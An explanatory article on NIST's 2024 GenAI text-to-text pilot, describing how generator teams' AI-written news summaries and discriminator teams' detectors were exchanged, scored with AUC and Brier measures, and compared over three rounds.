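# The NIST GenAI text-to-text pilot of 2024: how generators and discriminators were tested against each other

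## What was the pilot, and how did a team take part?

The NIST GenAI text-to-text pilot was an evaluation of AI-written summaries that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran from April 2024 to January 2025. "Text-to-text" means that both the input and the output were text. NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department that develops and tests technology for the government, companies and the public. Two kinds of team took part. Generator teams used AI systems to summarise sets of news articles, and discriminator teams built systems to estimate whether a person or an AI had written a given summary. NIST mixed the AI summaries with summaries by people, gave them to the discriminators, and used the discriminators' answers to judge both kinds of team.

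The pilot was the first project of NIST GenAI, a program for testing generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio, video or computer code. NIST (2024) announced the program in the same notice as four draft guidance documents on AI. It described the program as part of its response to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, and expected the work to inform the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST. One stated goal was to help people tell whether a human or an AI had produced a text, image, video or audio recording.

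### The terms and the task

A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that can write because it has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage word by word. In the pilot, "generator" meant a system that wrote summaries automatically, and also the team behind it. Each generator received a topic (a statement of the information somebody wants) and about 25 news articles, and had to answer the topic in no more than 250 words.

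A discriminator (the system or its team) received the summaries without the articles. It gave each summary a detection score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that the summary was more likely to be AI-written. Each set of outputs that a generator or discriminator team uploaded counted as one submission, and a team could make many.

NIST also ran baseline systems for comparison. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to write summaries, and two publicly known detectors, RADAR-Vicuna-7B and a RoBERTa-based classifier, to produce detection scores. Results appeared on public online leaderboards, which updated automatically whenever NIST's software finished scoring a submission. Each team saw a fuller report on its own dashboard.

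NIST's *GenAI* task page counts generators as successful when their text goes undetected and discriminators as successful when they classify the test material correctly. The agency's results report, *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), gives two reasons for wanting to know how often generators succeed. First, if AI summaries are indistinguishable from human ones, people have some guide to how far they can trust AI with work that humans traditionally do. Second, a generator that can actively mislead detectors matters for national security and public safety, because an adversary could use the same tool.

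### Why text, and what NIST left out

In a list of frequently asked questions dated 21 June 2024, NIST (2024) said the pilot's primary aim was to build and test the evaluation series' system for moving data, submissions and scores between NIST and the teams. Measuring the generators and discriminators was the secondary aim, and NIST called that part a "preliminary assessment". In their slides for the closing workshop, *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, Lee and Iyer (2025) similarly presented the pilot as a way to learn enough to design a larger study, which would realistically assess the gap between generators and discriminators.

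NIST's FAQ names text as the modality of the first stage and lists images, audio, video and code as later additions, but doesn't explain the order. Text was convenient because the articles came from a collection of newswire stories on an existing NIST website, so the agency did not have to assemble the source material itself. Text detection also needed improvement. In its report on the launch, TechCrunch said that studies and its own tests had found detectors shaky at best, "particularly when it comes to text".

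At a webinar for participants on 8 July 2024, NIST (2024) summed up the first stage as "Human or AI?" The second stage would consider whether readers would believe a text, and a later one might consider whether it was factual. (In NIST's *GenAI* text challenge for 2026, discriminators must also predict what share of the public would believe a text's main message.) The pilot therefore did not test whether discriminators could tell factual content from non-factual. Accuracy did not decide how a generator fared either. NIST ran automatic comparisons between summaries and their source articles, but its instructions to generators defined the goal as being indistinguishable from a human writer, so a summary with factual errors could still do well if it sounded human.

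The pilot also excluded text written jointly by people and AI. In *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)*, the specification for generator teams, Lee, Awad and colleagues (2024) assumed that AI had produced all of each generated text, and set aside cases where people use AI tools to rephrase, edit or correct their grammar. This made the answer key simple, since every summary was either human or AI, but it left out a very common way of writing with AI. The FAQ also excludes bias, fairness, the measurement of uncertainty, and methods such as watermarks that record where content came from.

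### Registering

Participants first signed in to the evaluation website with an account from login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service. They then filled in a profile with their name, country, affiliation and type of affiliation. Individuals could take part only on behalf of an organisation, which had to be a legally registered entity. Foreign organisations could apply, though NIST might put them through extra vetting.

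Next the participant created a "site", which is a team's shared entry on the platform, or asked to join one that a collaborator had created. Iyer and colleagues call a site a team. One user per site then chose the task (generator, discriminator or both) and handled the legal agreements required for it.

Discriminator teams signed one document, a data usage agreement, which set out how they could use the data NIST gave them. They downloaded the form, completed it and uploaded it through the website.

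Generator teams also received NIST's data, so they too signed a data usage agreement. They needed a data transfer agreement as well, because they sent their summaries to NIST, which passed them to the discriminator teams as test material. Teams emailed the transfer agreement to NIST's Technology Partnerships Office, and NIST accepted no changes to its wording. Someone with authority to bind the organisation had to sign it, so a researcher would often have needed an administrator's approval to enter a generator. At an American university, the signatory was usually the director of an office such as sponsored research, or a senior contracts officer, and at a company it was usually a director, president or vice-president.

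NIST said at its webinar that, once the paperwork was complete, approval took one to two days for a discriminator and one to two weeks for a generator. After approval, the data appeared in the team's account, and the team could create a slot for its system and start uploading.

### The rules

Most of the written rules are in the evaluation plan for discriminators, dated 1 April 2024 (NIST, 2024). Participants agreed not to inspect or annotate the test items by hand to work out who had written them, whether before, during or after the evaluation. They could not use the test set to train, model or tune their systems. They had to finish all training and model selection before a system received the test data, and the system could not keep learning while it processed the data.

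Systems also had to process each summary independently. The test sets contained several summaries of the same topic, and a system allowed to compare them might have picked out the odd ones. Someone who comes across a single suspicious text outside a test can't make that comparison.

A participant could submit only once in any 24-hour period. The plan does not explain the limit, but evaluations with a live leaderboard often use one to slow down, though not prevent, tuning to the test set. Each score gives a little information about the right answers, so a team that submits often enough can tune its system using the scores alone. It is unclear how strictly NIST applied the limit. One team had 92 valid submissions in the last round, but one a day from 4 November 2024, the planned release date of the last test set, to the close on 27 January 2025 would have allowed only 85. NIST may have counted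 by user instead of by team, or the real dates may have differed from the plan.

Discriminator teams ran their systems on their own hardware, so the bans on human inspection and on tuning rested largely on trust.

The main rule for generators was that all processing of the articles and all writing had to be automatic. NIST's software rejected submissions with empty summaries, missing topics or more than 250 words, and checked the text for toxic language. TechCrunch also reported that NIST would not accept systems trained on public data in breach of applicable laws and regulations.

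NIST promised to anonymise team names in its final report, and the published results identify teams only by codes such as 6fc49. Teams could report their own results, and the FAQ allowed them to do so in academic publications if they also gave the exact test conditions and the other teams' results. They could not advertise their standing, even if they had come first, or suggest that NIST endorsed their product. The current program-wide rules still ban such advertising, but they allow NIST to name participants publicly alongside their results and rankings.

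### The timetable, planned and actual

Under the April 2024 plan, registration would open on 1 May. Discriminators would then work through three test sets, with deadlines on 2 August, 18 October and 13 December 2024. The last deadline slipped by just over six weeks.

| Step | Plan of April 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Opens 1 May 2024 | Paperwork due by 12 July 2024 |
| Last discriminator submissions | 13 December 2024 | 27 January 2025 |
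| Workshop | March 2025 | 26 March 2025 |
| Results | February 2025, to discriminator teams | Slides at the March workshop; full report in June 2025 |

NIST gives 25 June 2025 as the date of the full report.

The generators' deadlines are less clear. The discriminators' plan gives only the dates when generator summaries were due to reach discriminators, which were 2 September 2024 for the generators' first round and 4 November for their second. The task page refers teams to a separate schedule. TechCrunch wrote at the launch that the first of two rounds would close on 2 August. This may have been the generators' first deadline, since generators had two rounds and discriminators had three, but the discriminators' first deadline was the same day. If the date did apply to generators, a team that filed its agreements on the last permitted day, 12 July, and waited one to two weeks for approval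 would have had one to two weeks left to produce its summaries.

### From 172 registrants to 13 teams

Iyer and colleagues report that 172 "entities" registered, and that 6 generator teams and 11 discriminator teams eventually took part. The 172 were most likely individual accounts rather than teams, since people signed up one by one and then joined a shared site. Lee and Iyer's slides list 172 registrants from 83 organisations, so it is fairer to compare the number of teams that submitted something with the 83 organisations.

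Counting each side separately gives 17 teams, but four entered on both sides, so the report's participation tables contain 13 distinct team codes. That is about one for every six organisations that registered. Lee and Iyer's slides label eight of the 13 as industry, four as university and one as government. NIST took these details from the participants.

The official counts differ slightly. Iyer and colleagues write that the participating teams came from 14 organisations, but their tables list 13 team codes. NIST may have counted itself, since it entered baseline systems. Lee and Iyer do something similar for the last discriminator round, listing seven organisations where the report's table shows six outside teams. The number of countries among the registrants is also uncertain. The March 2025 slides give 14 and the June report gives 13. Neither document explains the change, which does not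 affect the results.

Participation fell as the pilot went on. Three of the six generator teams from the first round returned for the second. The number of discriminator teams dropped from eleven to eight and then to six.

NIST has not published a reason why so few registrants followed through. There were about half as many generator teams as discriminator teams. The extra agreement and longer wait may have put off some generator teams, but generators also had a different task, so the paperwork cannot explain the whole difference. Lee and Iyer told the workshop that the study would have benefited from more developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Under NIST's program-wide rules, anyone who registers for a challenge now agrees to make at least one valid submission, a condition that the pilot's April 2024 plan lacked.

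## How did summaries pass from generators to discriminators?

NIST checked the summaries that the generator teams uploaded, mixed them with the human summaries, and released the mixture to the discriminator teams. NIST explained on the pilot's web page that new material from the generator teams would let the test sets keep up with the technology. Detectors that work well on one generator often fail on an unfamiliar one, as Iyer and colleagues note, so a fixed set of AI texts soon goes out of date.

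### The generator's task

Each generator had to turn a topic and its articles into one fluent, well-organised summary. Under the instructions, which Iyer and colleagues reproduce, teams had to write for a "supervisory information analyst" who needed the summary to make a decision. A sample summary that NIST showed at its webinar covers accusations that Amnesty International made in the 1990s against the authorities in Kenya, Rwanda, Germany and Afghanistan, and how those authorities replied.

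Summaries had to be plain text of no more than 250 words, and those well under the limit earned no bonus. Chatbots often use headings and bullet points, so requiring plain text removed one easy way for discriminators to spot AI-written summaries.

Each submission was a single file with one summary for every topic in the round. NIST's software enforced the word limit and checked that the file followed the required XML structure (a standard format for labelled text), that each topic appeared only once, and that the team had entered its system's running time as a number. The software then tidied the text, for example by removing extra spaces.

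The toxicity check came next, using Detoxify, a classifier for offensive language, and a second filter called Toxin. According to Iyer and colleagues, NIST either removed a flagged summary or warned the team, and at the webinar the agency said the warning would be an automatic email. The filters seem to have removed no summaries from the submissions NIST counted. The first generator round had 27 submissions covering 10 topics each, and the second had 21 covering 45 each. That makes 270 and 945 summaries, the same numbers that reached the discriminators.

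Generator teams got their first feedback from NIST's two baseline detectors. The software ran both on each submission and posted the results on the generators' leaderboard, so a team could try several versions within a round and see which got the lowest detection scores. One detector, RADAR-Vicuna-7B, is a classifier trained to recognise text written or reworded by the open language model Vicuna. The other is a RoBERTa-based classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a far weaker model than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The teams' own discriminators could still detect a summary that got past both.

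### The discriminator's task

Discriminator teams received each summary as a separate text file with a numbered name and no line or paragraph breaks. NIST's plan for discriminators specified an index that listed the files without their topics or authors. Discriminators did not have the source articles, so they could not check whether a summary matched them and had to rely on its wording.

However, the four teams that entered both generators and discriminators had received the articles for their generators, which had written some of the AI summaries. For the second test set, Iyer and colleagues excluded each team's scores on its own summaries from their comparisons.

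The discriminator's output was a table with one row and one detection score for each summary. NIST's software checked that every file had a score between 0 and 1 and that a single version of the system had produced all the scores. It also checked for submissions that gave every summary the same score. At least one evidently got through, because Lee and Iyer told the workshop that one submission had given every summary a score of 1. The software may only have issued a warning.

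### The three rounds

For each of 10 topics, the first test set contained four human summaries, four by GPT-3.5 Turbo and four by GPT-4. NIST generated the AI summaries itself, and the set included no work by generator teams. Lee and Iyer call this stage the generators' "Round 0" in their slides.

In their own first round, the generator teams summarised the same 10 topics. NIST put these summaries into the second test set, along with human and baseline summaries on 15 new topics. The second generator round covered all 45 topics, including the 10 already summarised, and its output went into the third test set.

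| Test set | Topics | Human summaries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Generator teams | All AI summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 0 | 64 | 104 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 270 | 430 | 530 |
| 3 | 45 | 180 | 108 | 180 | 1,215 | 1,503 | 1,683 |

Each new test set included all of the previous one. The second added 426 summaries to the original 104, and the third added another 1,153 to those 530. By the last round, a team that had taken part from the start had therefore already processed 100 of the 180 human summaries, but NIST did not tell teams which summaries were human.

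The human share of the summaries fell from 38% to 19% and then to 11%, because NIST had only four human summaries per topic while every generator submission added another AI summary. In the second test set, 89% of the summaries on the 10 original topics were AI-written, against 62% on the 15 new topics, which the generator teams had not yet worked on. A discriminator that compared summaries with each other could have used that difference, but the rules required discriminators to process each summary separately.

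Three teams returned for the second generator round. The 945 summaries they wrote for that round made up 63% of the AI summaries in the third and final test set.

GPT-3.5 has fewer summaries than GPT-4 because it could not handle every topic. It summarized 6 of the first 10 topics, 15 of 25 and 27 of 45, which is three-fifths each time, while GPT-4 summarized them all. Iyer and colleagues attribute the gaps to the limit on how much text a language model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The missing topics were presumably those with the longest articles. Because GPT-3.5 lacks these topics, comparing the two models over all their summaries partly compares different topics.

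### Where the human summaries came from

The human summaries were almost certainly about 17 years old. Iyer and colleagues trace the articles to the website of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of automatic summarisation contests that NIST began in 2001. They do not name a year, but the evidence points to 2007.

The 2007 contest had the same design. According to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, systems received 45 topics with 25 articles each and had to write summaries of at most 250 words. Much of the document's wording also appears in the pilot's instructions, including the line that a shorter summary earns no bonus. Four NIST assessors summarised each topic, which gives 180 human summaries, the same number as in the pilot's third test set.

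The shared wording could come from 2006 or 2007, because NIST set the same main task in both years. The topic numbers are better evidence for 2007. NIST's April 2024 plan for discriminators uses D0701 as its sample topic number, and Dang's (2007) slides for that year's workshop, *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*, include a topic numbered D0715D on the treaty banning land mines. The pilot's actual topics have codes such as "topic_3130". NIST may have renumbered them to make the source harder to look up.

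The articles came from the Associated Press, the New York Times and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and dated from 1996 to 2000. The assessors must have finished their summaries by late February 2007, because NIST needed them to calculate some of the results that its *DUC 2007 Guidelines* scheduled for return on 28 February.

The summaries' age makes their "human" label safe, because nobody in 2007 had a language model that could write a good summary of 25 articles. If NIST had hired people to write new summaries in 2024, some of them might have used ChatGPT, and the answer key would have contained errors that were hard to find. The old summaries were also good, so the pilot's generators were competing with practised writers. Dang reports that the ten assessors each averaged between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5 for how well their summaries answered the topic, while the best automatic system scored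 3.4.

A drawback is that language models may have learned from these texts. NIST's *DUC 2007 Past Data* offers some of the files only to people who request them and have signed a user agreement. This limits the exposure but does not rule it out, because researchers have used such data for years and print examples in their papers. *Multi-Document Summarization with Centroid-Based Pretraining* (2022), a paper on training summarisation systems, includes a full human summary about the civil rights lawyer Morris Dees and the Southern Poverty Law Center. The sample text in NIST's plan for discriminators has the same subject, so the printed summary probably comes from DUC 2007.

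A generator whose underlying model had learned from the human summaries might have imitated them better. Many detectors treat a text as AI-written when a language model can easily predict its words. Models easily predict text they have memorised, so these detectors might have mistaken some human summaries for AI ones. How often either happened is unknown.

The human summaries also shared a style. Ten NIST assessors wrote all 180 in 2007, in a compressed form that chatbots seldom use. The two texts on Morris Dees illustrate the difference. The sample in NIST's plan, which the accompanying example marks as AI-generated, opens with the claim that Dees and the center "played a central role in a series of articles", and it describes the articles rather than the events. The human summary starts with the founding of the center in 1971 and ends with a list of court awards in shorthand ("1987-$7 million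 against the United Klans of America"). One pair of texts is little evidence, but a discriminator could have learned to recognise these assessors' habits without learning much about human writing in general.

The Amnesty International sample from the webinar, whose author NIST did not name, has two spaces after each full stop, an old typist's habit. NIST's software removed extra spaces from the generators' summaries. If the human summaries were not cleaned in the same way, a discriminator could have identified some of them from the spaces alone.

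### How far the exchange resembled adversarial training

In its FAQ, NIST called the pilot a "generative adversarial (cat-and-mouse)" framework. Generator teams would revise their systems to make detection harder, discriminator teams would revise theirs to improve detection, and the process would repeat. The name is similar to that of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for training a model to produce realistic images or other data.

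A GAN consists of two neural networks that train together. The discriminator receives real and generated examples with the correct labels, and training adjusts it to separate them better. Training then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator is more likely to classify its output as real. The calculation for this step runs backwards through the discriminator, so it shows which small changes to the generator would help and by how much. These two steps repeat many thousands of times.

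The pilot gave generator teams much less feedback. A team could see its scores on the leaderboards, but it did not have the discriminators, so it had to guess which features of its summaries had identified them as AI-generated. People on the team then decided what to change, perhaps the prompt or the model.

The discriminators differed even more from their counterparts in a GAN, which learn directly from the generator's output. NIST banned discriminator teams from training or tuning their systems on the test sets and withheld the correct labels. To prepare for the next round, a team could look at its scores and train on other data, such as summaries it had produced with a public language model.

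The two sides also had little time to respond to each other. There were only two generator rounds, so a generator team had one chance to revise its system after other teams' discriminators had scored its summaries, and only three of the six teams took it. Under the April 2024 plan, the generators' new summaries would be released 17 days after the discriminators' second deadline, although the live leaderboard would have given teams some results earlier. NIST ended the pilot after the discriminators' third round, so the generators had no chance to respond to those results.

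## How were the two sides scored?

NIST judged both sides by the same detection scores, mainly using AUC and the Brier score. AUC depends only on the order of the detection scores, while the Brier score depends on their values.

### From cutoffs to AUC

To turn a detection score into a verdict, someone has to choose a cutoff and flag every summary that scores at or above it as AI-written. Each cutoff gives a true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of AI summaries flagged, and a false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of human summaries flagged. A lower cutoff catches more AI summaries but also flags more human ones.

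Suppose a discriminator gives two AI summaries scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two human summaries scores of 0.7 and 0.2. A cutoff of 0.8 flags one AI summary and no human ones, so the TPR is 0.5 and the FPR is 0. A cutoff of 0.65 flags one of each, so both rates are 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 flags both AI summaries and one human summary, so the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.5.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible cutoff, and AUC is the area under that curve. In the example, the curve has a height of 0.5 over the left half of the graph and 1 over the right half, so the area is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

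Counting pairs gives the same answer without a graph. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a paper on measures for classifiers, states the general rule, which for the pilot becomes:

AUC = P(AI score > human score) + ½ × P(AI score = human score)

The example has four pairs, each with one AI summary and one human summary. The AI summary has the higher score in every pair except the one where it scores 0.6 and the human summary scores 0.7, so AUC is 3/4. An AUC of 1 means that every AI summary scored higher than every human one, and random guessing gives about 0.5. Below 0.5, the human summaries tend to get the higher scores.

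NIST's April 2024 plan for discriminators made AUC the primary metric. One advantage is that AUC does not depend on the proportions of AI and human summaries, which changed a great deal between the three test sets. A drawback is that it covers every cutoff, including ones that nobody would use because they flag half of all human texts. NIST therefore also put some narrower measures on the discriminators' leaderboard:

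- TPR at FPR 0.1 is the share of AI summaries that a discriminator catches when its cutoff wrongly flags one human summary in ten.
- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the cutoff where the discriminator wrongly flags the same share of human summaries as it misses of AI ones. Lower is better.
- AUC at FPR 0.1 is the area under only the first part of the ROC curve, up to that false positive rate.
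- TNR at FNR 0.1 is the share of human summaries that a discriminator correctly clears when it misses one AI summary in ten.

In the four-summary example, TPR at FPR 0.1 is 0.5. The EER is also 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though AUC is 0.75. This happens because, with only two summaries of each kind, the rates can change only in steps of 0.5. An FPR of 0.1 is high for many uses. A teacher who checked 100 honest essays at that rate would wrongly suspect ten students.

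### The Brier score

All the measures in the April 2024 plan depend only on the order of the scores. The plan's task description allowed a score to be "any real number", although its file format required a number from 0 to 1. At the July webinar, NIST listed the Brier score as "coming soon". The leaderboard was already showing results for the first test set, so the earliest teams had submitted their scores when AUC was the main target. They had little reason to make those scores usable as probabilities, which may explain some of the poor Brier scores from the first round.

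The Brier score is a mean squared error. If p is a summary's detection score, the error is 1 − p for an AI summary and p for a human one. Iyer and colleagues calculate the two kinds separately, for n₁ AI summaries and n₀ human ones:

BrierT = (1/n₁) × Σ (1 − p)², summed over the AI summaries

BrierN = (1/n₀) × Σ p², summed over the human summaries

Brier score = λ × BrierT + (1 − λ) × BrierN

The T stands for "target" and the N for "nontarget". In the example, BrierT is (0.1² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.085, and BrierN is (0.7² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.265. Squaring makes the human summary with a score of 0.7 count heavily. Since squared errors are hard to picture, Lee and Iyer suggested taking the square root. This turns a BrierN of 0.265 into a typical error of about 0.51.

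The weight λ is the share of AI texts expected in practice. Iyer and colleagues note that this share is seldom known and that λ = 1/2 is customary, which gives the example a Brier score of 0.175. The weighting matters because AI wrote 89% of the third test set. A system that gave every summary a score of 1 would be wrong only on the 180 human summaries, so a plain average over all 1,683 would give it a good Brier score of 0.107, while equal weights would give it 0.5.

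### What AUC hides

A discriminator is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that AI wrote about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8. AUC does not measure calibration. The table gives illustrative numbers for six patterns that Lee and Iyer presented at the workshop. In each pattern, all summaries of the same kind get the same score.

| AI summaries | Human summaries | AUC | BrierT | BrierN |
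|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8100 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.8100 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.2401 | 0.2401 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0.0100 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.9025 |

The first four discriminators all have a perfect AUC, but with a cutoff of 0.5, the second labels every summary human-written and the third labels every summary AI-written. Both would still be usable with the right cutoff, but finding it requires texts whose authorship is already known. At the webinar, NIST asked teams to put a recommended cutoff in the name of each file they submitted. The analysis in the results report is instead based on AUC, BrierT and BrierN.

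Milder versions of the problem appeared in the first round. Against GPT-4, discriminator submission 25 had an AUC of 0.987 and submission 10 had 0.968. Submission 25 had a BrierT of 0.158 and a BrierN of 0.014, so its larger errors were on AI summaries. Submission 10 had a BrierT of 0.019 and a BrierN of 0.234, so it tended to give human summaries scores that were far too high. A university worried about false accusations would have good reason to prefer submission 25, even though the two AUCs barely differ.

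BrierT and BrierN are imperfect measures of calibration. Iyer and colleagues treat a BrierN above 0.25 as a sign of poor calibration. But a system that scored every text in the third test set at 0.89 would be almost perfectly calibrated for that set, though useless for telling texts apart, and would have a BrierN of 0.79.

Conversely, a low Brier score does not show good calibration, as Hoessly (2025) warns in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. In one simulation, predictions that were all 0.1 too high got the same median score (0.176) as predictions that were randomly 0.1 too high or too low, though only the first set had a systematic bias. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), the Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate the two classes, and statisticians can split it into parts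 to see which is causing a poor score. Iyer and colleagues instead split it by type of author, which shows where the errors fall but not whether recalibrating the system would fix them.

### Two goals for generators

Generators could pursue either of two goals, and NIST did not always distinguish between them in its documents. One was to produce AI summaries that were indistinguishable from human ones. Discriminators should then give both kinds the same spread of scores, with an AUC of about 0.5. The other was to mislead discriminators into scoring AI summaries as more human than the human ones, which would result in an AUC below 0.5 and a BrierT close to 1.

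In its June 2024 FAQ, NIST described generators as aiming to be indistinguishable and also as trying to lower the discriminators' AUC. Both goals require a generator to bring AUC down to 0.5, but they conflict below that, and NIST did not specify where generators should stop. The webinar slides listed a generator measure called "Discriminator_Max_AUC", apparently the best AUC that any discriminator achieved on a team's summaries, with higher values marked as better. Higher values are better for a discriminator but worse for a generator, so this was probably a mistake.

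One reason to pursue the second goal, according to Lee and Iyer, is that AUC depends partly on the human summaries, which a generator team does not control. But a team can try to make its own summaries score low on any discriminator, so that a reader who uses a cutoff of 0.5 will take them for human work.

For its 2026 text challenge, NIST (2026) chose the first goal. Its plan defines success for a generator as an AUC near 0.5 and a Brier score near 0.25, and describes completely fooling a discriminator as "an artifact of over-deception". Text that looks more human than human writing is still unusual, so a discriminator could learn to recognise it.

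### Testing the two goals

A discriminator can have an AUC of 0.5 even when its scores for AI and human summaries are distributed differently. Suppose it gives half of the AI summaries a score of 0, the other half 1, and every human summary 0.5. The AI summary then scores higher in half of the AI-human pairs and lower in the other half, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Yet anyone who noticed the pattern could identify every text, because only human summaries score 0.5. The equally weighted Brier score is 0.375, which would miss the 2026 target of 0.25.

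The Brier target is not enough by itself either. A discriminator that scores every text either 0 or 1 and is wrong about a quarter of each kind of text has a Brier score of 0.25 but an AUC of 0.75. A more direct test of the first goal would compare the full distributions of AI and human scores. Iyer and colleagues used such a test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but to compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

A generator's success at misleading discriminators also needs careful interpretation. In the third round, generator submission 95 produced an AUC of 0.0083 and a BrierT of 0.9999 against discriminator submission 474, which is nearly the best possible result for the second goal. The generator submission contained 10 summaries and the test set had 180 human ones, which makes 1,800 pairs, and the discriminator gave the AI summary the higher score in the equivalent of only 15. Replacing each p with 1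 − p would reverse the scores and raise AUC to 0.9917. The summaries were therefore very easy to distinguish from human writing, but the discriminator had the direction wrong. Its users could not have known that without some labelled examples, and the same reversal might have ruined its results against other generators.

A generator can also succeed because the discriminator is broken. In the first round, discriminator submission 15 scored both the human summaries and GPT-3.5's at or very near zero. GPT-3.5 thus appeared to meet both goals, with an AUC of 0.4818 and a BrierT of 1.0000, but almost any text would have done as well. This is why Iyer and colleagues say a generator may count as successful if its AUC is 0.5 or lower against all or almost all discriminators.

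### Reconstructing submission 397

Discriminator submission 397, from the third round, shows how much the published figures can reveal. Its AUC was 0.4972, with a BrierT of 1.0000, against four generator submissions. Against seven others its AUC was 0.9972, with a BrierT of 0.0000 and a BrierN of 0.0056. (The table of strong discriminator results puts the generator and discriminator submission numbers under each other's headings, so 397 appears there as a generator.)

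NIST has not published the individual scores, but a simple pattern would explain all these figures. If the system gave one of the 180 human summaries a score of 1 and the other 179 a score of 0, BrierN would be 1/180, or 0.0056.

If the system also gave 0 to every summary from a generator, each tied with 179 human summaries and scored below the remaining one. AUC is then (179 × ½)/180 = 0.4972, and BrierT is 1. If it gave 1 to every summary from a generator, each scored above 179 human summaries and tied with the remaining one. AUC is then (179 + ½)/180 = 0.9972, and BrierT is 0. Both results match the published figures to four decimal places.

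The system therefore probably gave yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, at least on these texts. In that case, BrierT is the share of AI summaries missed and BrierN is the share of human summaries wrongly flagged. AUC equals 1 minus the average of the two, so it adds no information. The system rated all the AI summaries from those four submissions as certainly human, although an AUC of 0.4972 would ordinarily suggest that it was guessing at random.

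### The workshop's rule for a win

For the workshop, Lee and Iyer scored each contest between a discriminator submission and a generator submission as a win or a loss. The discriminator won if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25. The win rates they presented for each round use this rule.

The threshold of 0.25 is the score of an undecided discriminator, one that gives every text 0.5, because its squared error is always 0.5². A BrierT below 0.25 means that the system did better on the AI summaries than it would have by giving them all 0.5.

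The rule does not use BrierN, however. A discriminator that scored every AI summary 0.91 and every human summary 0.90 would have an AUC of 1 and a BrierT of 0.0081, so it would beat every generator. Its BrierN would be 0.81, and at a cutoff of 0.5 it would label every human summary as AI-written. Iyer and colleagues report that some first-round submissions did have a BrierN close to 1.

A discriminator can meet the AUC condition while barely distinguishing human summaries from generated ones. A submission that scores every summary 1 has an AUC of exactly 0.5 and narrowly loses. If it lowered the score of a single human summary to 0.99, its AUC would rise just above 0.5 and it would win every contest.

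The rule can also be too harsh. A discriminator that scored all AI summaries 0.45 and all human ones 0.05 would separate them perfectly but lose, because its BrierT would be 0.3025.

Adding a limit on BrierN would close the main gap. Iyer and colleagues define a measure that could do this, BrierMax, which is the larger of BrierT and BrierN. To pick out the better discriminators in the first round, they require an AUC of at least 0.9 and both Brier scores to be no higher than 0.25. For the third round, though, they count a generator as doing well if AUC is at most 0.5 or BrierT is at least 0.25, which is the workshop's rule restated for generators instead of discriminators.

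### The quality of the summaries

NIST also planned to measure how well the generators' summaries used their sources. Iyer and colleagues list several automatic measures, some of which NIST would adopt. BLEU, designed for machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, and METEOR also counts synonyms and paraphrases as matches. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context. SUPERT picks out the most important sentences in the sources and measures how closely the summary matches them in meaning. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model with a task on the original text.

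At the webinar, NIST said it would compare each summary with each of the 25 articles on its topic. With 10 topics in the first round, each leaderboard figure would be the average of 250 comparisons. This method may undervalue a good summary that combines many articles, since such a summary will not closely resemble any one of them.

A high similarity score also doesn't mean that a summary is accurate. In the sample summary from the webinar, a review found that the German police "were not racist as a whole". Deleting "not" would reverse the claim but keep nearly all the shared words. The discriminators could not have caught this error without the articles.

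In the 2026 challenge, NIST asks some teams to write prompts that produce misleading but believable text, and it counts high believability as a success for the generator. A generator can therefore do well with false text.

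## What did the three rounds show, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Discriminators won 52% of their contests with generators in the first round, 56% in the second and 76% in the third. Lee and Iyer, who presented these figures at the March 2025 workshop, counted a win when a discriminator submission had an AUC above 0.5 and a BrierT below 0.25. They concluded that discriminators did well against all but a few generator submissions.

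### The results

In the first round, the discriminators faced only NIST's baselines, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each of the 50 discriminator submissions faced both models, and the discriminators won 52 of the 100 contests.

The quality of those submissions varied widely. Submission 12, from team 6655b, had an AUC of 1.000 against GPT-4, so it ranked practically every GPT-4 summary above every human one. Submission 78, from team 87a8c, had an AUC of 0.383 against GPT-4 and 0.340 against GPT-3.5, so it usually gave the human summary the higher score. Quality also varied within a single team. Submission 15, also from 6655b, scored both human and GPT-3.5 summaries at or near zero.

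GPT-4's summaries were no harder to detect than those of the older GPT-3.5. Iyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models' AUC values (p = 0.11). However, all 12 submissions they list as doing well against both models had a higher AUC against GPT-4. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nine of the 12 came from one team and GPT-3.5 had summarised fewer topics.

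The results became more mixed once the test sets included the generator teams' work. Iyer and colleagues report that some generators could deceive most discriminators, and some discriminators could detect the output of almost all generators. On BrierT, only a few generators did well against most discriminators.

Success often depended on which discriminator faced which generator. In the third round, discriminator submission 417 had an AUC of 1.0000 and a BrierT of 0.0000 against generator submission 114, but an AUC of 0.4006 and a BrierT of 0.9940 against generator submission 67. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would have detected all ten summaries in submission 114 and none of the ten in submission 67. Generator submission 114 almost completely fooled a different discriminator, submission 346.

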